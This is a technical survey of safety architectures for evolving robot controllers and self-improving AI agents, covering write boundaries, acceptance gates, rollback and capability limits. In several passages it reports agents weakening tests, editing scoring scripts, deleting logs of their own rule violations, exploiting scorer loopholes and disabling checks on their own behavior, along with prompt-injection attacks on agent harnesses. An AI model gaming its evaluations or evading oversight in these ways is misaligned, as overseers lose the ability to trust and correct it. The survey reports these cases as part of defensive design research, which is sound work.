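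The watchdog's waiting time adds to the stopping distance. A 0.25-second wait raises the worst-case delay from 0.1 to 0.35 seconds, and the robot then needs 30 centimetres to stop from top speed, assuming the circuit brakes as hard as the firmware would. A shorter wait reduces this distance but makes accidental resets more likely.

A current limiter can be a circuit with no software. A limiter set to 3.5 amperes would prevent the 6-ampere surge of a sudden reversal even if all the firmware had crashed. It would also weaken the brakes, because a motor's braking force depends on its current. The builder therefore has to measure the braking rate with the limiter in place.

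The strongest way to separate the safety code from the evolved program is to run it on a second chip. Sha's group worked on putting the trusted controller on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it. Nesti and colleagues avoided separate computers because they add size, weight and power consumption. For a small robot, the added cost is minor, since a chip like the one in Spork Factory sells for a few pounds and could run the stopping rule on its own. It would have to be the only chip connected to the motors and have its own connection to the distance sensor.

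### Replacing a faulty scheduler in Linux

Linux has a working system of this type for bytecode, though it controls processors rather than motors. A scheduler decides which program runs next on which processor core, and a feature called sched_ext lets users replace the normal scheduler with one written in eBPF. The verifier can confirm that a scheduler stays within its memory, but a scheduler that passes this check may still leave a program waiting forever.

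According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel removes the eBPF scheduler and returns every program to the normal scheduler if it detects an internal error or if a program that is ready to run stalls. An operator can force the same switch with a key combination. If the eBPF scheduler picks a core that a program may not use, the kernel chooses another. Programs in a higher-priority class can interrupt anything the eBPF scheduler is running. An operator could put safety code in such a class so that it would not have to wait for an evolved scheduler to run it.

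The normal scheduler acts as the fallback controller, but it takes over after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for a stalled program, which loses some time and then continues. A robot has to switch controllers before a collision, so Simplex monitors have to predict failures.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, used sched_ext for something close to an evolutionary search. Language-model agents study a workload, choose or write a scheduler, measure the result and try again, and a library keeps the schedulers together with their past performance. Before a scheduler goes into use, it has to get past three checks:

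- The kernel's verifier examines the bytecode.
- A separate analysis looks for flaws that the verifier misses, such as programs that never get a turn.
- The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where a crash does no damage.

The new scheduler then starts on a limited scale, and the system reverts to the old one if performance drops. The agents never get full administrator rights.

The team saw the need for this when it gave a coding agent an empty folder and full permissions, and asked for a simple scheduler. Only one of three attempts succeeded. That attempt took 33 minutes, and its scheduler was slower than the normal Linux scheduler on some workloads. With the new system, the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast as under the normal scheduler, mostly because the agents selected and tuned existing schedulers. A newly written scheduler reduced the average delay for a set of batch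 jobs by 20%. The evaluation covers speed and cost, but not whether the checks or the automatic reversion would catch a bad scheduler.

### Safety layers for adapting robots

None of the robots described so far combines evolved bytecode with separate safety firmware. The hobby robot Zero ran evolved commands on a real chip, apparently with nothing to limit its servo. Nesti's rover has a safety layer but uses neural networks instead of bytecode. Two other projects propose a protective layer for a controller that changes during use, one only on paper and the other only in simulation.

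*Artificial DNA* (Brinkschulte, 2018) describes machines whose control program is a list of standard parts, such as sensors, filters and controllers, with their settings and connections. The list is usually smaller than a kilobyte. Each processor has a fixed library containing the code for the parts, so the list is similar to bytecode and the library to an interpreter. Brinkschulte built a self-balancing vehicle this way. When one of its three computers lost power, the other two took over its work, and the vehicle stayed upright.

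Evolution was left for future work, with a proposed *safeguard unit* to make it safe on a real machine. The system would copy part of the list and let evolution change only the copy. Both versions would run, and the safeguard unit would compare their outputs. The copy's output would go to the motors if the copy did better, and the original's would go if the copy did worse or its output came too late.

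Because the original runs all the time, a tested fallback is always ready. The weakness is that the safeguard unit compares versions using the same fitness functions that guide evolution. On the example robot, a copy that drives faster but scrapes the furniture would count as an improvement, and the safeguard unit would give it control of the motors. A Simplex monitor instead checks whether the robot can still stop, regardless of the fitness score.

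Bertoni's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots*, treats the two questions separately. A neural network steers a simulated Thymio, a small two-wheeled educational robot, around obstacles. The network evolves through a very simple search. In every other period, the robot tries a randomly mutated copy of its best network and keeps the copy if the score improves.

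Bertoni added five reflexes that the search cannot change. They respond to edges, imminent collisions, overheating motors, extreme temperatures and steep slopes. Each reflex outputs a velocity vector, or nothing if there is no danger. The software adds these vectors to the network's own and drives the wheels with the sum.

When the front sensors detect an edge, the reflex outputs full speed backward. For an obstacle, it outputs half speed backward, so a robot going at full speed slows to half and still makes contact. Bertoni chose this because some tasks require a robot to touch things.

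Adding the arrows makes it easy to attach reflexes to an existing controller, but it means that no reflex can overrule the network. If the network requests full speed forward at an edge, the sum is zero and the robot stops. Now suppose there is also a wall close behind. The collision reflex adds half speed forward, and the sum becomes

$$1 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5,$$

which is half speed forward, over the edge. Bertoni doesn't report this case, but it follows from the design. A fixed order of priority, with the edge reflex first, would prevent it.

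In the simulation, the reflexes kept the robot away from a hole, a hot area and a ramp, though Bertoni gives no success rates. The robot still fell sometimes because its ground sensors detected an edge only at the last moment. At first it also fell whenever it reversed over an edge, since a real Thymio has no rear ground sensors, so Bertoni added some to the simulated robot. The temperature and slope reflexes still failed when it was moving backward.

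The score is calculated from the wheel speeds after the reflexes have acted, so a network that keeps triggering them tends to score worse. The search therefore tends to favor networks that avoid danger, and the reflexes remain in place for those that don't.

### Controlling how robots reproduce

Safety code on a robot doesn't control how many robots there are or what later generations will be like. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider robots whose bodies evolve along with their programs, with 3D printers and robot arms building the offspring. They worry that such robots could multiply until they use up local resources, or do their task in harmful ways, such as cutting up car tyres for rubber. They also think evolved robots might come to make decisions for people.

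Eiben and colleagues mainly propose that robots should be able to reproduce only in a central facility. Its operators could limit the number built each day, test each new robot before releasing it, and use a "kill switch" to stop reproduction altogether. They could also inspect a new genome before building the robot, and destroy the genome if it failed a safety test. Eiben and colleagues also propose simulating where evolution is heading. They admit that accurate predictions are not achievable, but point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact.

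Eiben and colleagues also discuss giving robots built-in values, such as having no wish to reproduce on their own. These values would be in the genome, where later generations could lose them, and the researchers say relying on them would be risky. They would check that every new robot still had the values.

Even the external controls might fail. Robots might stop reporting their data, though a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft could partly prevent this. Robots might also evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds that make the people in charge hesitate to switch them off. These concerns come from an ethical analysis without experiments, and some involve technology that did not exist in 2021.

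For the example robot, the laptop is the reproduction center because every new genome comes from it. Closing the laptop ends the search, but the robot keeps running the last program it received. The firmware could stop the motors whenever it loses contact with the laptop. Like the other rules, this one would have to be outside the genome.

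## Protecting the fitness evaluator and the update process

The laptop that scores the example robot's programs and sends them to the robot needs as much protection as the firmware, because it determines which program the robot runs. Suppose again that the safety code fails once in 10,000 interventions. With the same firmware, a program that triggers the safety code once a day will cause a collision about every 27 years, while one that triggers it once a minute, eight hours a day, will cause one about every three weeks.

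Some harms, such as scraping furniture, have no firmware rule, so only the fitness score discourages them. If the software that installs new genomes can also install new firmware, anyone who controls that software can remove the stopping rule. Safety code therefore includes everything that decides which programs survive and reach the robot, and all of it has to be outside the write boundary.

Random mutation of 64 instructions cannot reach the laptop's files, but a language model that writes the candidates may well be able to, because it often works in a folder of files that may include the evaluator.

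### What can go wrong with each part

| Part that evolution can write to | Possible result on the example robot |
|---|---|
| Fitness evaluator | An edit gives every program the top score, so selection no longer removes the ones that scrape furniture. |
| Hidden tests | A program contains a memorized route for each test floor and fails on any other. Reading the tests is enough for this. |
| Logs | A program hits a wall and deletes the record, so the builder has no reason to look into it. |
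| Permissions | A genome gains a host function that saves settings, and can then change the stopping distance. |
| Rollback copies | After an accident, the builder restores an earlier program and gets the faulty one back. |

Several of these have happened in self-improving software agents. Such an agent usually evolves its *harness*, the software around a language model that supplies its context, carries out its tool calls and checks its work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys these systems and cites audits in which agents weakened tests, suppressed error codes, edited scoring scripts and deleted logs of their own rule violations. In other work, evolutionary search produced programs that looked up the answers to visible tests and failed completely on hidden ones. Outsiders can also interfere by poisoning training tasks, and a few such tasks were enough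 to make an agent write itself permanent rules that switched off security checks in later work.

The survey's rule is that the part that changes "must never control its own permission boundaries, grading harness, or audit logs". Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the tests, scoring scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. They also say a modified harness should never have wider permissions than its parent.

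Enforcing a rule in code is more reliable than telling the agent to follow it. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's experiments, a search that could edit only written instructions added a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change. The agent still broke the rule in 6 of 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, compared with 3 such finishes before the rule was added. With a harness whose code blocked these exits, there were none. These numbers are small, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent also ignored an instruction when it disabled a check on its own behavior.

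### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with an explicit write boundary between a fixed part, called the kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel), and an editable part, called the genome. The system works on problems whose answers a program can check, and it runs two evolutionary loops. In one, Claude agents write and improve solutions to a research problem. In the other, a *meta agent* edits the genome, which contains the agents' prompts, tools, skills and notes, and the meta agent's own instructions.

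A component belongs in the genome if an agent might have a good reason to change it, and in the kernel if changing it would let the agent alter its own grade. The kernel therefore holds the scorers, the private tests, the spending limits and the archive of earlier genomes. It also records the agents' tool calls itself instead of relying on their reports, and scores every solution in a new sandbox. The agents' sandboxes never contain kernel code, private tests or passwords.

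A change to the genome has to pass an acceptance gate, which is also in the kernel:

1. The meta agent studies recent runs and proposes one edit, with its evidence and a prediction of what will improve.
2. The kernel rejects the edit if it changes anything outside the genome or more than 12 files.
3. The kernel runs the edited genome on two sets of programming tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, neither score may fall by more than 0.03.
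4. The edited genome may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
5. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel sets the edit aside for a human to review.

The last step is useful because a sudden large gain may mean that a test is broken or that an agent has gamed it. But this step can never apply with the present tasks, because the current genome scores 0.927 on one set and 1.000 on the other, so no edit can gain more than 0.073.

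The gate has evaluated only one edit that the system derived itself. The edit added four pieces of advice drawn from 16 earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. It raised the first score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the second at 1.000, but it cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected it. All the system's discoveries, including four results in quantum information that beat the published records, therefore came from the original genome.

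The gate worked as designed, but one rejection on cost is weak evidence that it would stop a harmful edit. None of its five tasks tests safety, so an edit could remove a precaution written into the genome without changing either score.

### Errors in a protected evaluator

The boundary prevented agents from changing the scorers, but agents still exploited the scorers' faults four times, usually within one round of search. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add. An agent turned four of the network's five weights into constants, which the scorer did not count, and reported a network with one weight. In another task, a formula for partial credit ranked a failed solution above a valid one. The other two cases came from a search for planets, in which agents submitted many glitches and other doubtful signals because the scorer gave credit for them.

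In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan repaired the scorers and attributes the trustworthy results to private tests and deliberate attempts to fool the scorers, rather than to better instructions.

A more worrying error came up when the system wrote its own evaluator. The task was to find a smaller *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The record for 31 inputs was 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the evaluator reversed the ends of the scoring range, so a network with $n$ comparisons scored

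$$\frac{n-175}{11}.$$

This gives larger networks higher scores. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record network scored 0.455, while a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364.

None of the checks caught the error. The kernel confirmed that the evaluator counted comparisons correctly, but not that better networks scored higher. A second agent tried and failed to cheat the evaluator in 23 ways, but it assumed that the scoring range was intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but did not work out why. The error did no harm because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated the network as a step backward and left it out of the report.

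The missing check would have been easy to add, because the kernel already had test networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons and only had to confirm that their scores fell in that order. On the example robot, a collision penalty with the wrong sign would favor programs that steer it into furniture, even if evolution could not write to any file on the laptop.

The agents cannot change the kernel, but Ganesan can. Ganesan repaired several bugs in it, including one that had kept the first 16 runs out of the system's memory. The kernel also contains a list of strategies, short instructions on how to approach a problem, which Ganesan rewrote or extended by hand three times. The first session after the rewrite for mathematics produced one of the four quantum results. Under the system's rules, these were changes to the kernel, so they did not pass through the gate.

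Ganesan says these edits were decisive for several results and does not count them as self-improvement. They also put the operator in the trusted base. Claude is in the trusted base too, to some extent, because it helped write the kernel and the scorers and supplies the agents they evaluate.

### Evolving a safety layer

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately put safety code in the genome. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions planted by an attacker as if they came from the user. A harness can defend against this, for instance by marking outside text as untrusted or checking each action before it happens. Wang and colleagues evolved the entire harness, using GPT-5 to write the changes.

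Only the harness can change. The agent's language model, the tasks, the tools and the code that judges success are fixed. Each candidate runs in a separate process with no network access or passwords, and can read only its own files and Python's standard library. To use a tool, it sends a request to a controller outside the genome, and the controller carries out the action. The controller has the same role as the example robot's host functions.

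The system therefore has two layers of safety code. The evolved harness protects the user from attackers, and the fixed controller protects the evaluator and the computer from the evolved harness. If a mutation ruins the harness, the candidate fails its tests but cannot change the tests or their results.

Attackers succeeded in 282 of 560 test cases (50.4%) against the initial harness and in 17 (3.0%) against the selected evolved harness. A harness that refused every request would also block attacks, so Wang and colleagues counted how often the agent completed the user's task in the same cases. That count rose from 202 to 219. CaMeL, a published defense, stopped every attack in their tests but completed none of the tasks. However, when users themselves requested the operations that attackers wanted, the agent completed 25 of 28 with the evolved harness, down from all 28.

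A second search evolved new attacks against harnesses that had withstood the old ones. It kept an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task, and 82 of these attacks were added to the tests. Among harnesses at least as useful as the selected one, the best from the harness search that used the new attacks allowed 17 of 560 attacks to succeed, compared with 146 for the best from a search with the same starting point and budget but without the new attacks.

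The search selected harnesses by their results on these same 560 cases, so the 3.0% may not hold for other attacks. When the team used the evolved harness with a different language model, 15 of the 82 newer attacks succeeded, compared with 58 for the initial harness.

A 3% failure rate is a large improvement for an agent that reads email, but it would make a stopping rule useless. A builder could evolve a layer that steers the example robot around obstacles more skilfully, as long as the firmware's stopping rule stays in place beneath it.

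### How small losses add up

An acceptance gate has to compare each candidate with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal over many edits. The Infinity Machine uses the current genome, and Ganesan reports both the cost limit and the scores relative to it. In the one reported test, the current genome was also the original, so the choice made no difference yet.

Suppose that ten edits pass the gate in a row, each with the largest permitted loss. The total loss is

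$$10 \times 0.03 = 0.30,$$

which would reduce a score of 0.927 to 0.627 without any edit breaking the rule. The cost could rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which would take the test run from 2.72 dollars to about 157. The gate's settings also include a minimum gain of zero. If this means that the two scores combined may not fall, the scores could drift much less, but the cost could still multiply.

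A meta agent that is trying to raise a score is unlikely to lower it ten times in a row. A safety test result is more vulnerable to repeated drops, because the search may have no reason to improve it. If the example robot's first program passes all 100 obstacle courses, and each new program is allowed to pass three fewer than its predecessor, the program after ten edits could fail 30 of them.

Comparing every candidate with the original program prevents losses from compounding across successive updates. Shah and Kathrotia's mathematical definition of the gate takes the starting harness as one of its two inputs. Wang and colleagues require a harness to keep at least 80% of the initial harness's successes before it can become a parent. The initial harness completed 202 tasks under attack, so every parent must complete at least 162. If each harness only had to keep 80% of the previous harness's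 successes, the number could fall to about 22 after ten steps.

Their requirement covers usefulness but not security. In a comparison run that followed a single line of descent, attack success fell as low as 28.0% but was back up to 44.1% for the last harness. The main search keeps a tree of earlier harnesses, so it can return to a better one after a bad change.

A fixed comparison also has a weakness, because a program that has improved a great deal can lose all of that improvement and still match the original. A careful gate would compare each candidate with both the original and the best program so far.

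### When old test results no longer hold

A program can also become unsafe without changing. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check a user's permission before acting. Language models edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. One edited program passed every test even though it stored the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed.

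The researchers then introduced a rule under which permission could depend on a grant higher up. Withdrawing that grant did not change the token's version number, so programs with the shortcut continued to act after the permission was gone. The earlier safety tests had been accurate only for the old rules. Under the new rule, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe, while all the original programs remained correct.

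An archive can keep an unsafe program in use long after new tests have exposed it. The team ran 48 searches using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. When selection relied on the old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct program. Running the current tests on the archived programs led to a correct choice in all 48 searches. Further tests with new combinations of events still found 6 of the 48 chosen programs unsafe, compared with 24 when selection used the old scores, so retesting can miss failures that the tests don't cover.

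Rejecting bad edits isn't enough either, because the current program may be the one that failed. A gate that rejects every candidate often leaves the current program running, as the Infinity Machine's gate does. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 systems unsafe, while returning to the original made them all safe.

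A rollback copy must also pass the current tests, since some programs that had passed the old tests failed under the new rule. In Zhang and colleagues' *validated rollback*, the system returns to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or pauses if there isn't one. In their main study, this produced final programs that were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

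The original program was also a better starting point for repairs. The team gave language models six rounds to fix 42 failed programs. Editing the failed program left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one, though the difference varied between models. All these experiments began with a correct original and assumed that the tests were right, which a robot builder cannot take for granted.

For the example robot, a switch to polished tiles or a heavier load would be a change like the new permission rule. The archived scores would come from conditions that no longer exist, so the builder would have to retest a program before restoring it. If every program failed the retest, the robot should stay parked.

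### New tools without new permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which agents can write their own tools without needing more and more permissions. A human sets the first agent's permissions, and any agents it creates can have no more than it has. The system is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

When an agent starts, L3M creates a *capability token* for each of its permissions, such as writing to one folder or contacting certain websites. Every operation that touches files, the network or another program requires the matching token. An agent makes a new tool by writing a small Lean program that declares which kinds of operation it uses. L3M rejects the program if it contains unsafe code or uses an undeclared kind of operation, and makes the tool available only if the agent already holds the necessary tokens.

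For example, a tool that counts unfinished items in a set of files needs only permission to read them. Limiting permissions in this way on the example robot would let evolution build new routines from the three existing host functions but never add a fourth.

Lean has checked proofs of several of the rules:

- A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders.
- A new agent's permissions do not exceed those of the agent that created it.
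- L3M creates a token only for a permission that the agent has.
- A tool that L3M accepts directly names only approved functions.

These proofs cover separate checks, and no proof combines them into a guarantee for the whole system. A check during the build, not a theorem, prevents token forgery. Eisenach and colleagues rely on argument and testing to show that a malicious tool cannot do damage while L3M is loading it. The trusted base also includes the Lean compiler, six small C files, Linux and the programs that L3M starts.

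The restrictions reduced how many tasks the agents solved. On 37 command-line tasks with three attempts each, L3M agents solved 41.7% when they could run shell commands without review, and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. The agents' own tools made little difference, since the figure without them was 24.3%.

An agent with permission can also edit L3M's source code, and then the proofs need protection. L3M will not compile if an edit makes one of its theorems false, but it will compile if the edit also weakens the theorem to match. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that someone other than the optimizing agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, including the assumptions that the proofs may use.

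## Harmful effects that break no rule of the sandbox

Suppose that the robot's interpreter, safety code and fitness evaluator all work exactly as the builder intended. The robot drives onto a loose cable, too low for its distance sensor to detect, and the cable jams the wheels. The program keeps requesting full speed. Each stalled motor draws 3 amperes, less than the current limiter's 3.5, and its winding produces

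$$I^2R = 3^2 \times 2 = 18 \text{ watts}$$

of heat, which a small motor cannot survive for long.

If an interpreter bug let a program cross the sandbox boundary and change the stopping distance, the builder could fix the bug. Here every part worked as designed, so the builder has to think of the harm and add a rule against it.

### Four kinds of uncovered harm

The burned-out motor is an example of a *physical side effect*, such as heat, vibration or radio emission, that no rule limits. Vibration from a program that keeps reversing the wheels might shake the distance sensor loose.

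Other harm comes from sequences of permitted actions. Turning on the spot scuffs the floor slightly, and the safety code rightly allows it. But a program that turns on the same spot for eight hours may wear through the varnish, and a rule that checks each request separately cannot prevent that.

A program can also *change its surroundings so that the safety code's sensors give false readings*. For example, a robot might spin on a rug until it pushes up a ridge, then climb the ridge and tilt backward, with its sensor pointing over a low box at the wall beyond. The reading indicates a clear path, so the safety code allows full speed toward the box. Because the speed limit reduces how much floor the robot covers, selection can favor programs that cause such readings, unless the collisions lower their fitness more than the extra speed raises it.

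The remaining kind is *reliance on a quirk* of one device or simulator. If the robot's left motor is slightly weak, evolution may settle on a program that requests 63 for the left wheel and 60 for the right. On a second robot with equal motors and wheels 15 centimetres apart, the same program makes the robot veer right by about 6 degrees a second. The robot may then scrape along furniture beside it, where it has no sensor.

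### Thompson's circuit

The classic case of reliance on a quirk comes from hardware evolution, where the genome describes a circuit instead of a program. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an FPGA with a 64 by 64 array of configurable cells. Evolution could configure only a 10 by 10 corner of the array, using a genome of 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and the circuit had no clock or external timing components.

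A computer loaded each of 50 circuits onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the difference in average output voltage. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued to generation 5,000, and the experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

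The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady at 43°C and at 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

All of these circuits were within the rules. The chip's internal connections run in one direction only, so no configuration could damage it. Thompson could therefore let evolution try any pattern of bits without a validator. The one-way connections protected the chip but did not restrict which of its physical properties a circuit could use.

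Circuits evolved on newer chips show the same dependence. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others of the same model. The copies produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips at frequencies within 6% of each other. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that Thompson's tone experiment also works on a modern chip.

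### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that used signals from outside the experiment. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches, and the genome determined which switches were closed.

Random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was just noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

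$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency and $k$ is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 hertz, the score was simply $a$. The equipment took 20 samples of each circuit over 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, as an aerial. The score depended only on the output, so a received signal counted as much as a generated one.

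Besides radio, nearby equipment also affected the circuits. Some of Layzell's circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, chosen from 90 submissions. The collection is weak evidence of how often such results occur, because Lehman and colleagues had asked for surprises.

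In one account, Robert Feldt used a simulator in 1997 to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a braking cable. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that its value in the simulator overflowed to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same commands could have torn the aircraft apart.

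In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could not open or close it. They expected the arm only to push a small box around clumsily, but the search found ways to force the gripper's fingers open by hitting the box, which let the arm hold and carry it. In a separate simulation, a bug had disabled an arm's main motor. The evolved controllers moved the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole arm. Disabling a motor for safety therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the movement it normally drives.

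In a third case, robots evolved to mislead one another. Small robots with blue lights earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, which looked alike from a distance. When some robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots sometimes evolved to light up at the poison instead. Selection can therefore favor false signals. Fixed safety code would be an easier target in one way, because it cannot adapt, while the misled robots were also evolving.

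### What an interpreter leaves open

Thompson's and Layzell's genomes controlled electrical connections directly. The example robot's genome is data, read by a processor whose clock gives voltages time to settle before the next step. `STORE 3` therefore has the same result on a warm chip as on a cool one, unless the chip fails. Bytecode instructions also cannot build an aerial.

The hobby robot Zero has less of this protection because its evolved commands read the chip's pins directly. An unconnected pin can pick up electrical noise, much as Layzell's circuit board did.

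Even a well-confined program affects how long the processor takes, how much power it uses and how the motors move.

Timing matters most on larger robots, where evolved code and safety code may run on separate cores that share a cache. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) reports that memory accesses from other cores of a Raspberry Pi 3 slowed an artificial test program by a factor of up to 346. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) tested 32 real-world benchmark programs on two other boards and found worst-case slowdowns of 44.2 times on one and 22.5 times on the other. If the robot's half-millisecond safety code ran 44 times slower, it would take 22 milliseconds, too long for its 10-millisecond schedule.

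People designed those attacks, but an automatic search can find similar ones. *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?* (2018) describes a search that adjusted interfering programs on five chips. The adjusted programs slowed the benchmarks in 98% of benchmark-chip combinations, with results similar to those of handwritten programs. But that search rewarded slowdowns, which a robot's evaluator would do only by accident. The example robot's programs also have 16 bytes of memory, far too little to flood a cache. A WebAssembly module with 256 megabytes could flood one much more easily.

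Evolved code can strain a processor when that is the goal. *MicroGrad* (2020) reports that earlier tools for generating processor stress tests, which aim for extremes of power use, heat and voltage noise, mostly used genetic algorithms. But those tools choose the code that the processor executes, while sandboxed bytecode runs through an interpreter whose own code is fixed, so the evidence may not apply to it.

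*Data dependent energy modelling for worst case energy consumption analysis* (2015) measured how much data alone can change the power use of a fixed program on an AVR microcontroller, from the same family as the chip in Spork Factory. Random data made little difference, and a genetic algorithm found data that raised the power only slightly further. The estimated maximum was about 21 milliwatts, while the stalled motor's 18 watts is more than 800 times as much. A bytecode genome has somewhat more influence than ordinary data because it selects which of the interpreter's routines run, but it is unlikely to overheat such a chip.

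The interpreter restricts movement least, because the program's purpose is to move the robot. The gripper and swinging arm cases required only movement commands, which bytecode could also have issued. Feldt's result could occur with bytecode too, since the flaw was in the simulator's arithmetic. These cases are therefore more relevant to the example robot than the evolved radio is.

### Limits on totals and rates

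Harm that builds up over time needs a limit on the total. For the stalled motor, suppose that the motor can lose 3 watts of heat continuously and can safely store another 150 joules. At each time step $\Delta t$, the safety code can update the stored heat $E$:

$$E \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; E + (I^2R - 3)\,\Delta t\big).$$

It switches the motor off when $E$ reaches 150. A cold motor stalled at full voltage reaches this limit in $150/(18-3) = 10$ seconds. A motor that draws 0.5 amperes in normal driving produces only half a watt, so it never reaches the limit.

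The total has to carry over when a new genome arrives. If it reset each time, every program could add another 150 joules, and ten one-minute trials could leave 1,500 joules in a motor that can store 150. Similar totals could limit turns on the spot or battery use, but the builder needs a separate total for each kind of harm.

The total must also measure the right resource. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair tool that had to work within a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

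Limiting how fast a wheel request can change reduces vibration. If a request can change by at most 10 percentage points per pass, going from full speed forward to full speed backward takes 20 passes, or 0.4 seconds. But a program could still alternate between 5% and -5% on every pass and shake the robot weakly 25 times a second. The firmware should apply the limit before the safety code acts, so that the limit can't slow an emergency stop.

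Coarser timing would limit the small, fast vibrations. If the firmware accepted new wheel requests only five times a second, a program could complete at most 2.5 back-and-forth cycles a second. The change would also make it harder for a program to rely on timing differences of a few milliseconds between robots. Steering would be clumsier, however, because at top speed the robot would travel 10 centimetres between requests. The safety code would still run every 10 milliseconds.

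Coarser motor timing does not stop programs from slowing each other down through a shared cache. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) found slowdowns of up to 8.7 times on a Raspberry Pi 4 when programs used the same bank, or section, of the cache, but none when they used different banks. It proposes a bandwidth limit for each bank. Another approach is to calculate the worst delay in advance, as *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) does for pairs of benchmark programs. In an evolutionary search, one of the two programs keeps changing, so the builder would need a limit on the delay that holds for every possible genome.

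### Independent sensors and varied tests

A tilt sensor would detect that the robot had climbed the ridge in the rug, and the safety code could then stop relying on the distance reading. A bumper switch would detect the box, but only on contact. Extra sensors work best if they fail for different reasons, because two distance sensors on the same bracket would both point over the box.

Multiplying two sensors' failure rates can underestimate how often both fail at once. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million only if their failures are independent. An evolutionary search doesn't choose situations at random, and if missed obstacles raise the score, selection will favor programs that cause both sensors to fail together.

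Testing on several devices makes an evolved design less likely to rely on one device's quirks. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but warned that no set of tests could cover every combination. The builder of the example robot could run each program on three robots and keep the lowest score, which would require three times as many trials.

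There is some evidence that varied or realistic tests help. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits that worked in several areas of a chip. They also evolved circuits on a real chip that controlled a simulated robot. The simulation used motor and sensor responses measured on the real robot, with realistic noise. When the task was to find a target in an empty arena, one of the best controllers had a score on the real robot that was 96.3% of its score in simulation.

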